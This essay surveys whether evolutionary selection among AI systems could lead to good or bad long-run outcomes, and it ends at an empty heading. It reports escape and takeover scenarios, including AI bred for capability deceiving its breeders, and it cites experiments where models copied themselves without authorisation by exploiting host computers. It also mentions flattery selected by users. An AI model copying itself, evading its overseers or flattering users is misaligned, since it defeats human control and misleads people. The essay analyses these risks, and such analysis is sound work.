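# Evolutionary selection as a route to good long-run outcomes from advanced AI

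## How selection can act on populations of AI systems

Evolutionary selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable types leave more copies than others. It produced eyes, immune systems and human beings without anyone planning them. Some writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether competition among many AI systems could similarly produce a good long-run future without anyone specifying it in advance. Some answer yes, or yes if people steer the competition, while others expect the same process to remove whatever people now value. Both sides assume that selection can act on AI systems, and this claim is the easiest to check because much of it depends on definitions and arithmetic.

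The idea that selection could act on machines is older than the computer. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, the writer Samuel Butler obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. In June 1863 he published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He traced machinery back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley as if they were primordial life forms, and supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn that remark into a formal model of when such dependence would favour helpful AI. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, applied the idea to artificial organisms. They expected these organisms to have some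 conscious control over their reproduction, so that traits acquired during life would pass to offspring and change would be extremely rapid. They thought the outcome could be the "ugliest terrestrial disaster" or the "most beautiful creation of humanity". Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, a book about the researchers in that field, quotes them as expecting this within fifty to a hundred years, so from about 2040 on.

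### The three conditions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for selection. The members of a population have to differ (variation), copies have to inherit the differences (heredity), and the differences have to affect how many copies there are (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires genes, cells or a wish to reproduce.

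AI systems vary because developers keep changing them, for example by retraining a model on new data or fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). A model's traits are heritable because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with access to the weights file can copy it. A successor can also inherit some of these traits when developers start from the old weights, reuse the old training recipe, or train the new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). A lineage is a group of systems that are linked in these ways and share heritable features.

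Which models multiply depends on money. Somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that every running copy of a model uses. If customers pay more for a model than it costs to run, its owner can deploy more copies and train a successor. Otherwise, the owner withdraws it. Lo and Zhao describe the same three processes and add that they work even if no system intends to reproduce.

Selection among lineages is different from learning within a single training run. Reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that earn reward and weakens the others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) follows the psychologist B. F. Skinner in describing this as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, but the responses that multiply are all within one system. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026)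 treats the two processes separately. It proves what a single model must learn to predict text as well as possible, and makes its claims about competition between models conditional on separate assumptions of heredity, variation and selection. Improvement in one model during training is not, by itself, evidence that selection is acting on a population of models.

Pilgrim and colleagues designed a market for arithmetic answers in which all three conditions hold. Its twenty agents all ran the same large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the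 market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second, where average token use also fell from 309 to 160. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so the change happened in the population and not through any agent strategising.

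The fall to 10% accuracy is a stronger result than the climb to 94%, because it went against the drift that occurred without selection. When the researchers ran a version with no payments and removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewording step may tend to make prompts more thorough on its own, which could account for some of the climb to 94%. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The experiment is still a toy one, with one model, one kind of sum, and two traits that the researchers chose because they already knew that working longer helps with arithmetic. The strength of selection among commercial models remains unmeasured.

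### How this differs from biology

Organisms copy themselves with errors, which supply the variation that selection acts on. A developer, by contrast, can copy a set of weights exactly a million times, so a trait doesn't erode through copying alone. Extinction is also less final than in biology, because an owner who keeps the file can bring back a discontinued model. But exact copies share weaknesses, and Lo and Zhao point out that instances with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once.

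Variation in AI is mostly designed. A developer who wants a model that writes better code can work towards that directly instead of relying on chance. AI systems also pass on acquired improvements, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Systems might also borrow from unrelated ones. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, and suggests that a language model could identify a function it lacks and then find code that supplies it.

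How much faster does this make things? In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, offer a model simple enough to follow by hand. Each individual in a lineage takes action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. The environment, which is the same for everyone in a given generation, rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* the rest of the time. Individuals who took the rewarded action leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none. The lineage therefore grows by a factor of *mf* in some generations and *m*(1 − *f*) in others, and its expected logarithmic growth is

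log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always takes the likelier action eventually dies out, in the first generation when the other action pays. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

a quantity known in information theory as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

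Lo and Zhao then change the environment and ask how long each kind of evolution takes to recover. With fixed inherited behaviour, recovery can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the right behaviour. With inherited learning, recovery time doesn't depend on how rare those individuals are, because every individual can move towards the right behaviour. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster still, although on hard problems the gain from adding variants levels off. This ranking holds only when learning is effective enough, and it was proved for a model with two actions, so it is little evidence of how fast any real AI lineage would adapt.

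In the model, if agents judge their variants against a mistaken target, generating more variants only makes them reach that target sooner. Selection on actual outcomes can correct the population's course, perhaps slowly, but it favours whatever grows fastest, which is the model's only standard of correct behaviour.

The last difference from biology is that people still decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and copy. Selection on present-day AI therefore resembles livestock breeding more than natural selection in the wild, and most of the current argument is about how long that will remain true.

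### Whether today's systems qualify

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, popularised the evolutionary argument about modern AI with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He compared advanced AI agents to competing organisms, whereas earlier writers had pictured a single powerful optimiser in one laboratory. The fullest recent statement is *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and say such systems "may soon emerge". They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without that control.

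The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that people will breed AI for cognitive ability, which makes a system better at deceiving its breeders and escaping. By contrast, people bred animals for traits such as milk yield that had no bearing on whether the farmer could control the herd. Imperfect control also selects for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

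The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is further off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he agrees that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. He and Simon Friederich also accept that AI development already meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it, and that planners now direct nearly all of AI's evolution.

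So there is less disagreement about the three conditions than the papers' titles suggest. In a loose sense, variation, heredity and unequal multiplication are already present in the ordinary training and selling of models. Müller and his co-authors say a stronger form may come soon, in which the systems' own behaviour drives their reproduction and nobody can stop it.

There is little evidence about how soon the ecosystem scenario could arise. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They grant that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, but it does show that one ingredient of the scenario exists. They also argue that breeders can only test how a complex system behaves,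 and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures, which seems right. Their appeal to the converging "intuition" of experts is weaker, especially in a letter whose full title calls the threat too grave to be left to intuition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more useful complaint that nobody has a measurable test for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

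Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubts that AI evolution will produce anything like an organism's drives. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and natural selection has given it internal mechanisms that steer it away from fatal mistakes. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen traces all biological value back to such mechanisms. He argues that language models lack them because users select technology for its usefulness, not its ability to survive and reproduce. If the power failed, a model would stop without doing anything to restore the supply. He considers flattery the characteristic fault of products selected this way.

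Heylighen's account is a good explanation of where selfish drives came from in animals, and a fair reason not to assume that a chatbot has them. But it has a gap as an argument about selection. A model comes to have more copies by being useful to users, so selection for usefulness is already selection for multiplication. The distinction makes little practical difference as long as customers reward what they actually want. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, however, the payment rule rewarded brevity, and the surviving agents were brief and nearly always wrong. The self-copying experiments also count against Heylighen's claim that a model takes no steps towards its own continuation, although they don't show whether anything like a drive caused the behaviour.

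### What a cost of one per cent does

Suppose lineage A puts all its resources into copying itself and doubles each period. Lineage B spends 1% of its resources on something else, such as composing music or keeping a promise, and grows 1.98-fold. If they start at the same size, B's size relative to A's after *n* periods is (1.98/2)ⁿ = 0.99ⁿ. B is about 90% as large as A after 10 periods, 37% after 100, and 1% after 458. If B diverts a small fraction *f* of its resources, it falls to 1% of A's size after roughly 4.6/*f* periods, which is about 90 periods when *f* is 5% and 4,600 when *f* is 0.1%.

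A steady difference in growth that is too small to notice over ten periods can determine who holds nearly everything after five hundred. A slight misjudgement can slow growth as much as slight generosity does. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a lineage that acts as if an event has a 63% chance, when the true chance is 70%, loses about 1% of its growth in each generation.

The example assumes that the cost is constant. If the 1% buys goodwill that later brings in customers, B may not fall behind. Or B might stop spending while the competition lasts and start again afterwards. The example also assumes that the lineages don't interact, so A can't rob B, and they can't trade or form an alliance.

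The assumption that growth never ends leaves out more than the other two. Starting from a single copy, 458 doublings would make about 10¹³⁸ copies, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even at one atom per copy, A would run out of matter after about 265 doublings, when B would still be about 7% as large as A. A 1% disadvantage therefore can't reduce B to 1% of A's size through growth alone. It can if competition continues after growth stops and copies of A steadily take over machines that ran copies of B. The ratio of B to A then keeps falling, and B shrinks in absolute terms, which it never did while both were growing. If each lineage instead has secure control of what it owns when growth ends, the ratio stops changing.

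### Who sets the terms

What AI lineages compete for depends on rules that someone may or may not be able to change. Under open competition, no one can set or alter the rules for everyone. Under steered selection, competition still determines which lineages win, but humans or institutions deliberately set the rewards and penalties, as a regulator does when it fines a certain kind of failure. In a chosen future, someone decides what the outcome should be and brings it about, and any remaining competition has no influence on the result.

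The breeder scenario can occur without steered selection. A company that decides which of its own models to release is a breeder. If ten such companies share a market, each fears losing customers to the others, and no authority can bind them all, the result is open competition among breeders. Each company can choose its criteria, but a company whose criteria put it at too great a disadvantage will lose out to its competitors, as lineage B does. Humans can therefore control every individual model without controlling how the population changes. The writer Guive Assadi calls the bad version of this an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

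Steering selection does not guarantee good outcomes either. Charging by the token steers selection towards systems that use fewer tokens, and in the experiment that was enough to ruin the answers, even though nobody had asked for wrong ones.

### Fitness and value

Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. One of the prompts that did well in the token market began by telling the model it was a "silent calculator". An agent as inaccurate as that market's final population would have lost 350 units a round in the market that fined errors and gone bankrupt after about three rounds. Because the payment rules differ, the same agent giving the same answers would have different fitness in the two markets, so fitness can't be a measure of how good the answers are.

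Biology has many similar cases. The HUN-REN centre mentions the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate its hosts although it is far simpler than they are. The virus is fit in the evolutionary sense, but its spread doesn't make the world better.

Types that spread are not necessarily bad. In the market that fined errors, agents multiplied by doing what the customer wanted, and the resulting population was right 94% of the time. Inferring that a type is good because it wins requires assuming that the environment rewards what is valuable, and that assumption has to stay true for as long as the competition runs. Anyone who expects selection to produce a good or bad future therefore has to explain what would keep the assumption true or make it fail.

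## The case for leaving the future to open competition

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks competition has served life well enough that people should let it keep shaping their descendants. He accepts that this carries risks, but thinks rule by a single power that nobody can replace is riskier. Much of his case is a reply to Scott Alexander, who fears in his blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that competition will eventually strip away everything people care about.

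### Alexander's traps

Alexander describes fourteen situations in which people who follow their own incentives bring about a result that hardly any of them want. He uses the name Moloch, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for whatever keeps such situations going when nobody is in charge of them.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that pollutes the water. If all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's pollution, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. The other 999 farmers together lose $999. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, those farms earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the farms still running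 filters earn $300 each.

The farmers fall into this trap by choice, but another example adds selection. Rats reach an empty island, live well and compose works of art until their numbers outgrow the food. Some then give up art to spend more time foraging, and in each generation they die at a slightly lower rate than the artists. Eventually no rat composes anything. The artists are like lineage B in the earlier arithmetic, except that they actually disappear, because the island is full.

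Alexander generalises from such cases. Whenever a competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something it values, the others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Afterwards their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

He names four restraints that have so far prevented this. Competitors sometimes have more resources than they can use up. Bodies have physical limits, so starving a worker soon becomes unprofitable. Markets and elections reward people for satisfying customers and voters. And people can coordinate through governments, professions or social disapproval.

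Alexander expects technology to weaken all four limits on competition. Minds that can copy themselves would quickly fill any surplus. Machines don't need rest. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't cut wages too far while it needs Ethiopian workers, but robots that pick coffee would remove that need, and people without wages would soon stop mattering as customers too. Coordination fails once something appears that is stronger than all the coordinating parties. He imagines competitors eventually giving up consciousness because it no longer helps them win.

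Alexander thinks a well-run country doesn't solve the problem, because it still has rivals abroad and must match them or spend ever more on keeping them out. Only a ruler who had permanently beaten every rival would be free of the pressure. Alexander thinks an absolute monarch has that freedom inside his own country, but everyone there is subject to his whims, and he still has foreign rivals. So Alexander wants what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. In Alexander's version, that power would be an AI that shares human values and is so far ahead of everyone else that it could permanently suppress all competition.

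### Hanson's answer

Hanson begins with the origins of human values. Some preferences are general and robust, such as wanting respect and wealth. Others, such as a liking for certain body shapes, are deeply embedded but less robust. Still others, such as which accomplishments people admire, depend on culture. Natural selection and competition between cultures produced all of these preferences, and also produced the art and love that some people fear competition threatens.

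Hanson then points out that competition has run for about four billion years of life on Earth, including at least half a billion years of animals with brains, without destroying all value. He also thinks those lives were on average worth living, which is a separate and more disputable claim.

His third step is that firms, empires and institutions tend to decay or destroy themselves, and the wider world has kept going because healthier rivals took their place. He calls competition at the largest scale the only robust remedy so far. He doesn't object to cooperation inside the competing units, which may be very large, and is concerned only with the outermost level. If one system covers everything, nothing is left to replace it when it decays. Its rulers would also have a motive to forbid distant settlement, because distant settlers would be hard to control.

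The claim that competition protects against decay is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. No global system has existed, so the cases of decay all come from organisations that had rivals. Competition also produces some of the dangers it is supposed to cure. Two states in an arms race can destroy each other and everyone else, leaving no healthier rival to replace them.

Hanson's last step is to accept moderate value drift, meaning change over generations in what the most influential agents want. Suppose most of our descendants get so used to communicating by text that they lose interest in sound, and music becomes a niche taste, though they still enjoy art in other forms. He doesn't find this terrible, and certainly not terrible enough to justify a desperate gamble on one all-powerful AI.

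He grants that such an AI might be worth creating if people could do it easily and reliably. He would even accept a low chance of success if every alternative led to almost no value. Let *C* be the expected value of a competitive future, *G* the value of a future under a benevolent AI ruler, and *p* the chance that an attempt to create the ruler succeeds. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than *C*. If *C* is a tenth of *G*, the attempt needs more than a 10% chance of success. If *C* is practically zero, as Alexander fears, almost any chance is enough. Both men could accept this inequality and still disagree about the attempt, because their estimates of its terms differ so much.

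Hanson recommends innovation for ordinary traps. He says people have usually thought of plausible solutions already but lack the small trials that would persuade others to join in. The farmers could try a binding filter contract on one small lake before asking anyone to impose it on a thousand.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson also predicts that value drift will end with agents that want descendants directly. Most animals want food, sex and status rather than offspring as such, and pursuing those things used to produce offspring. When circumstances change, as they did with contraception, the old wants stop leading to reproduction and selection has to replace them. An agent that wanted descendants directly could find new ways of getting them each time the world changed, so its wants would never need replacing. Hanson expects competition to produce such agents relatively soon on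 evolutionary timescales, and he says that no descendant would need to change its values after that.

This prediction brings Hanson close to Alexander. A creature that values only reproduction would compose music only when music helped it reproduce, which is how Alexander's rats end up. Hanson can reply that much of what people enjoy might survive as a means to reproduction, because creatures that reproduce successfully will still need curiosity, allies and skill. That may be right, but it relies on a guess about what will be useful, and it gives no reason to expect that joy in particular will stay useful.

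### Where they disagree and where they don't

The dispute is partly about what "Moloch" means. Hanson takes it as a name for competition and objects that competition deserves credit for whatever has gone right among living things. Several readers told him that Alexander only meant that people get stuck in bad equilibria. Hanson replied that this doesn't support putting one AI in charge of everything. He is right about the traps, since the fish farmers need an enforceable rule for one lake, not a single ruler over everything. But Alexander also argues that any government able to fix its own traps still has outside competitors, and Hanson's reply does not answer that separate argument for a single AI.

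They agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think the present is an unusually rich period, which Hanson calls the dreamtime, and expect it to end. Both know that markets often serve customers well. They disagree about how bad the end state of competition would be, and about how likely a single ruler is to turn out benevolent and stay that way.

Other critics think Alexander is too gloomy even about the present. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that the real world doesn't work as the essay describes. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* traces the pessimism to an assumption that people are entirely selfish, and proposes that 95% selfish would be enough to let niceness win. But in the fish farm example, if 95% selfish means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, he counts the $999 he costs the others as about $50, and still comes out $249 ahead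 by switching off his filter. He would leave it running only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. A little kindness could achieve much more if it led farmers to shun or fine defectors, because that would change the incentive.

### Katja Grace's replies

Hanson has tested his view in public conversations with people who fear AI. Frank Lantz, a game designer, summarised several of these conversations in his own words in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. The fullest summary covers Hanson's debate with Katja Grace, an AI researcher.

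Grace argued that the future goes badly if most of its resources go to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replied that human attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have already changed enormously, and asked what AI adds. Grace said that people's views about means have changed, but that a core of values, such as wanting to experience happiness, has changed little. Hanson said that ancient peoples cared much less about happiness than we do.

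Grace then suggested that biology limits how far human values can vary, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson answered that anthropology shows humans are highly plastic. He also expects AI to inherit many human values, because companies sell more of a product that acts as though it shares its customers' values. Adults put the same kind of pressure on children until the children acquire the values they have been acting out. But children start with brains like their parents', and nobody knows how much the result depends on that, so comparing AI to children assumes much of what Grace was questioning.

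Grace's next example was an AI that only wants profit. Hanson pointed out that people can't tell whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit, so they are in a poor position to fault an AI's motives. Grace agreed about the uncertainty, but she was sure that a world where nothing happened except a number going up in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about, because nobody in it would be experiencing anything.

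Hanson answered that experience might cost little. He argued that if customers care whether their AI cooks and chauffeurs have experiences, they will pay extra for the ones that do, and he guessed at least 5% more. Grace thought customers might prefer the ones without experiences, and doubted that they would think much about the long-term ethics.

Under Hanson's proposal, customers can pay only for the appearance of experience, because nobody has a test that distinguishes it from real experience. The premium also lasts only as long as the customers who care have money to spend. If the premium disappears and experience uses even 1% of a lineage's resources, the lineage falls behind as lineage B did, and selection works against the trait that Hanson expects the market to protect.

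Hanson and Grace also disagreed about how abstractly to describe a value. A person might not mind losing a particular song as long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop as long as music survived, or losing music as long as people still enjoyed some difficult and expressive skill. Hanson was bothered that there is no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that if you value something, you have a reason to preserve it. It seems fair to side with her, since some cases are clear even when the boundary isn't. For example, someone can be unsure whether hip hop has to last but quite sure that enjoyment should.

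Finally, Grace asked about delaying change to gain more control over it. Hanson thought delay would make little difference in the long run and would be unfair to descendants, who should choose for themselves what to become. He imagined engineers in 1960 spending twenty years deciding what all future computers might be like, and learning almost nothing because they hadn't built any. Grace replied that the engineers of the time did build the computers they wanted.

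Even a pause of a million years would use up only a thousandth of the billion years that Hanson considers, so his better argument against a pause is that it might become permanent. An authority strong enough to hold back change everywhere for that long might never give up its power, and civilisation would then stay in one solar system and slowly decay.

### Is fear of AI a fear of change?

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, made the same argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just appeared. He summarises them as arguing, roughly, that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. An AI that becomes far more powerful than people will therefore, in their view, want things nobody can predict, and most of those things are easier to get if it kills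 everyone. They also argue that the AI probably won't feel joy or happiness, since these are rare among possible minds.

Hanson objects that the argument proves too much, because it applies to any descendants who change. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a large, altered "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. He also doubts that joy is rare, that past training predicts nothing, and that people can influence AI only at the start. He suggests there might instead be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

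Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster. He replied that culture changes quickly too, and that he sees no reason to count years when what matters is how many events the creatures live through.

Hanson's objection works against the claim that a mind's history tells you nothing, but it is weaker against the claim that a human history tells you far more than an AI's does. Mowshowitz made the second claim in his own conversation with Hanson, which Lantz also summarises. He said he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because of the physical and biological features that humans share. On that view, human descendants could change a great deal and still keep something he cares about, but he couldn't be as confident about an arbitrary AI.

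Two readers of Hanson's essay disagreed about how well anyone could have predicted the results of evolution. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gives a creature crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a new stimulus that resembles the old one will set them off. Erich Grunewald doubted that the same method would have predicted poetry, monasteries or the peacock's tail. He allowed that it might show that training will go wrong somewhere, but wasn't sure this would help anyone make a safer AI.

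### Cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has spent much of his time on cultural drift, a worry in tension with his confidence in competition. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". His list *My Culture Posts* begins with the April 2024 essay "Beware Cultural Drift" and includes more than twenty further posts from September 2024 to February 2025.

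*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines the argument of a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Evolution between species does more to produce well-adapted creatures than evolution within a species, and Hanson thinks the same holds for cultures. Selection between cultures only works if there are many of them and the badly adapted ones shrink or die.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that neither condition now holds. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by elites around the world. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and societies honour activists for cultural changes that have little to do with adaptation. Differences in birth rates still select between cultures, but this takes centuries.

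The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows how these changes combine. Let *z* be how well a culture suits its circumstances and *w* the number of successor cultures it leaves, with *w̄* as the average of *w*. The change in average suitability from one generation to the next is

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term measures selection between cultures, and is zero if there is only one culture or if all of them survive equally well. The second measures changes within each culture. Less variety and weaker selection reduce the first term, and faster internal change increases the second. If these changes are unrelated to adaptation, suitability will tend to fall, since most random changes to a complicated working system make it worse.

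Hanson's main evidence for cultural drift is falling fertility. But "drift" in biology means random change without selection, and selection may be what is spreading the ideas that lower birth rates. When people learned most of their ideas from their families, an idea that left its holders childless tended to die with them. People now learn mostly from strangers, so such an idea can spread even if its holders have no children. If this is happening, selection is as strong as ever, but it favours the ideas at the expense of the people who hold them.

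Either way, the diagnosis complicates Hanson's general case for open competition. He warned that a world government would end competition at the largest scale. By his own account, competition between cultures has nearly ended without one, because a few cultures won and absorbed the rest. Open competition can apparently eliminate the variety it depends on. AI doesn't obviously solve this problem, since a few companies deploying millions of exact copies of their models could leave very little variety to select from.

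Hanson concludes that any successor to humanity must be adaptive. In *Robin Hanson: A Successor Must Be Adaptive*, an episode of Faggella's podcast about life after humanity, he warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust. Unless we change course radically, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it. However, adaptiveness is a matter of fitness, and a successor could adapt very well to its circumstances and still have nothing in its life that Grace would recognise as good.

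### Other arguments for successors

Others besides Hanson welcome successors to humanity, but they rely less on selection. Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future, and how people should define and create such a "worthy successor". A system could win every competition and still fail to meet his standard. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, relies on selection for part of his case. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no unified authority, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most resources and power. This last point is a prediction about who will win. He welcomes the outcome because he regards it as a great transition in which design takes over from replication. The founding notes of effective accelerationism,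 a movement that favours faster technological progress, argue from thermodynamics that physics favours forms of life and civilisation that capture more energy, and that people should help this tendency along. This comes close to treating fitness as a measure of worth, which Hanson's argument doesn't need to do.

### How much the past record can support

Hanson's case relies heavily on four billion years in which competition didn't destroy everything of value. But nobody could have observed the opposite, because a planet where competition had eliminated all creatures that care about anything would have no observers.

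Suppose competition is equally likely to be gentle, so that value survives four billion years of it on 90% of planets, or harsh, so that value survives on 1%. Someone who treats Earth as a planet picked at random will conclude from its history that competition is gentle, with about 99% confidence. But in either case, every observer lives on a planet where value survived. Someone who accounts for this by asking only how likely an observer was to see survival will find that it was certain in both cases, and stay at 50%. Under a rival rule, finding yourself alive should make you favour possibilities that contain more observers, which restores the 99%. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is correct, so the length of the record is much weaker evidence than it looks.

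This objection doesn't apply to all of the record. Observers could exist as long as one line of creatures with experiences survived. If crows and octopuses also have lives that matter to them, they are additional evidence that competition doesn't readily eliminate such lives, because human beings could have existed without them. Art, friendship and play among humans are similar evidence, because they survived competition even though, as far as anyone knows, people could have been observers without them.

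Selection also biases the judgment of people who look back and approve of what it produced, because it shaped them. Lantz reports that Hanson himself, in conversation with Mowshowitz, listed what people of the past would dislike about the present, including the abandonment of their gods, disrespect for elders and families, and self-indulgence. Mowshowitz thought most of these people would change their minds on reflection. Both agreed that the world of a billion years from now would at first repel most people today. The record therefore shows that each age has had creatures who valued something, but not that the values of any earlier age survived.

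The more serious difficulty is that past competitors couldn't redesign their own minds. An animal that might have bred faster without play or affection had no way to remove them, and evolution could only modify brains bit by bit, through intermediate versions that all had to work. Culture changed what people enjoyed but gave no one the power to remove enjoyment. Alexander fears a competition among minds that copy themselves and edit their own code, and there is no example of one in four billion years of evolution. Hanson thinks the extreme outcomes are cartoonish, and told Grace he couldn't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour an AI obsessed with paperclips. He is probably right about paperclips, but it is much easier to imagine an efficient worker with no inner life winning.

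None of this makes Alexander's remedy, a benevolent AI ruler, any safer. Such a ruler has no track record, and discounting the history of competition lowers confidence in *C* without raising *p*.

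## Whether competition still changes values when agents plan ahead

Competitors in the past could hardly plan for distant descendants or redesign their own minds. Alexander's rats lose their art because none of them can plan. A rat that could plan might stop composing while food was short and start again once its family held the island. If agents can postpone acting on their values, competition may stop changing those values. Decoupling is the point after which differences in values no longer affect which agents win. Anyone who expects decoupling to come early has much less reason than Alexander to fear competition.

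### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, made an argument of this kind in a 2013 blog post. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy immediately and lets the second spread unchecked, it will soon have very few resources left to use. So it also gathers resources, defends itself and expands, or it finds allies to help stop the copier. For a long time the two agents behave much the same, and the selfish one has no special advantage.

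Christiano gives two reasons why evolution hasn't worked like this so far. First, animals follow local drives, as Hanson also observes, and don't reason backwards from a distant goal. Second, and similarly, human organisations that value growth for its own sake expand readily, while those that would grow only as a means to something else struggle to do so without compromising their purpose.

His other reason is that people are very bad at passing on their exact values. Parents can't choose what their children will want. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire staff, who shape what it does, so its values drift back towards those of the people available for hire. A machine that could give its successors exactly its own values wouldn't have this problem.

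Once both obstacles are gone, Christiano expects the people who care most about the future to have the most influence on it. "What natural selection selects for is patience", he writes. Patient investors end up with more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and in politics they will work on what government looks like in a century instead of on this year's fights. He expects wishes about what happens to oneself to die out eventually, leaving wishes about society on the longest timescales.

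The last step is Christiano's empirical guess that those remaining wishes, without people's near-term interests, look roughly like their stated moral views. He expects these views to disagree in many places but to come closer together on reflection. He thinks a future based on the mixture might be ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he is judging mostly from academics and intellectuals. Losing nine-tenths of the possible value would be a large loss, but far better than the total loss Alexander fears.

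### Two funds

If two funds each earn 5% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a fifth of its return, the second grows at only 4%. After a century the first is 2.6 times as large as the second, and after 1,000 years it is about 14,000 times as large (1.05/1.04)¹⁰⁰⁰. No real fund could grow at 5% for that long, since one dollar would become more than 10²¹ dollars. But the ratio depends almost entirely on the one-point gap in growth rates, so it would be similar if both funds grew more slowly with the same gap.

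Spending on champagne slows the second fund's growth as much as spending the same amount on orphanages. A third fund that reinvests everything for 1,000 years, and plans to build orphanages after that, grows exactly as fast as the first during those years. So competition favors savers over spenders, but it doesn't favor kind people over selfish ones except where the selfish ones want their pleasures now.

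It also doesn't change the mix of values among the savers. If 1% of people are patient today, and four-fifths of them are kind and the rest cruel, the patient may end up with nearly everything, but four-fifths of them will still be kind.

The third fund must eventually start spending. If its rivals are still competing then, it falls behind just as the second fund did. If the competition never ends, it can keep its place only by never building an orphanage. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if there is a time after which spending is safe.

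### Patient fanatics

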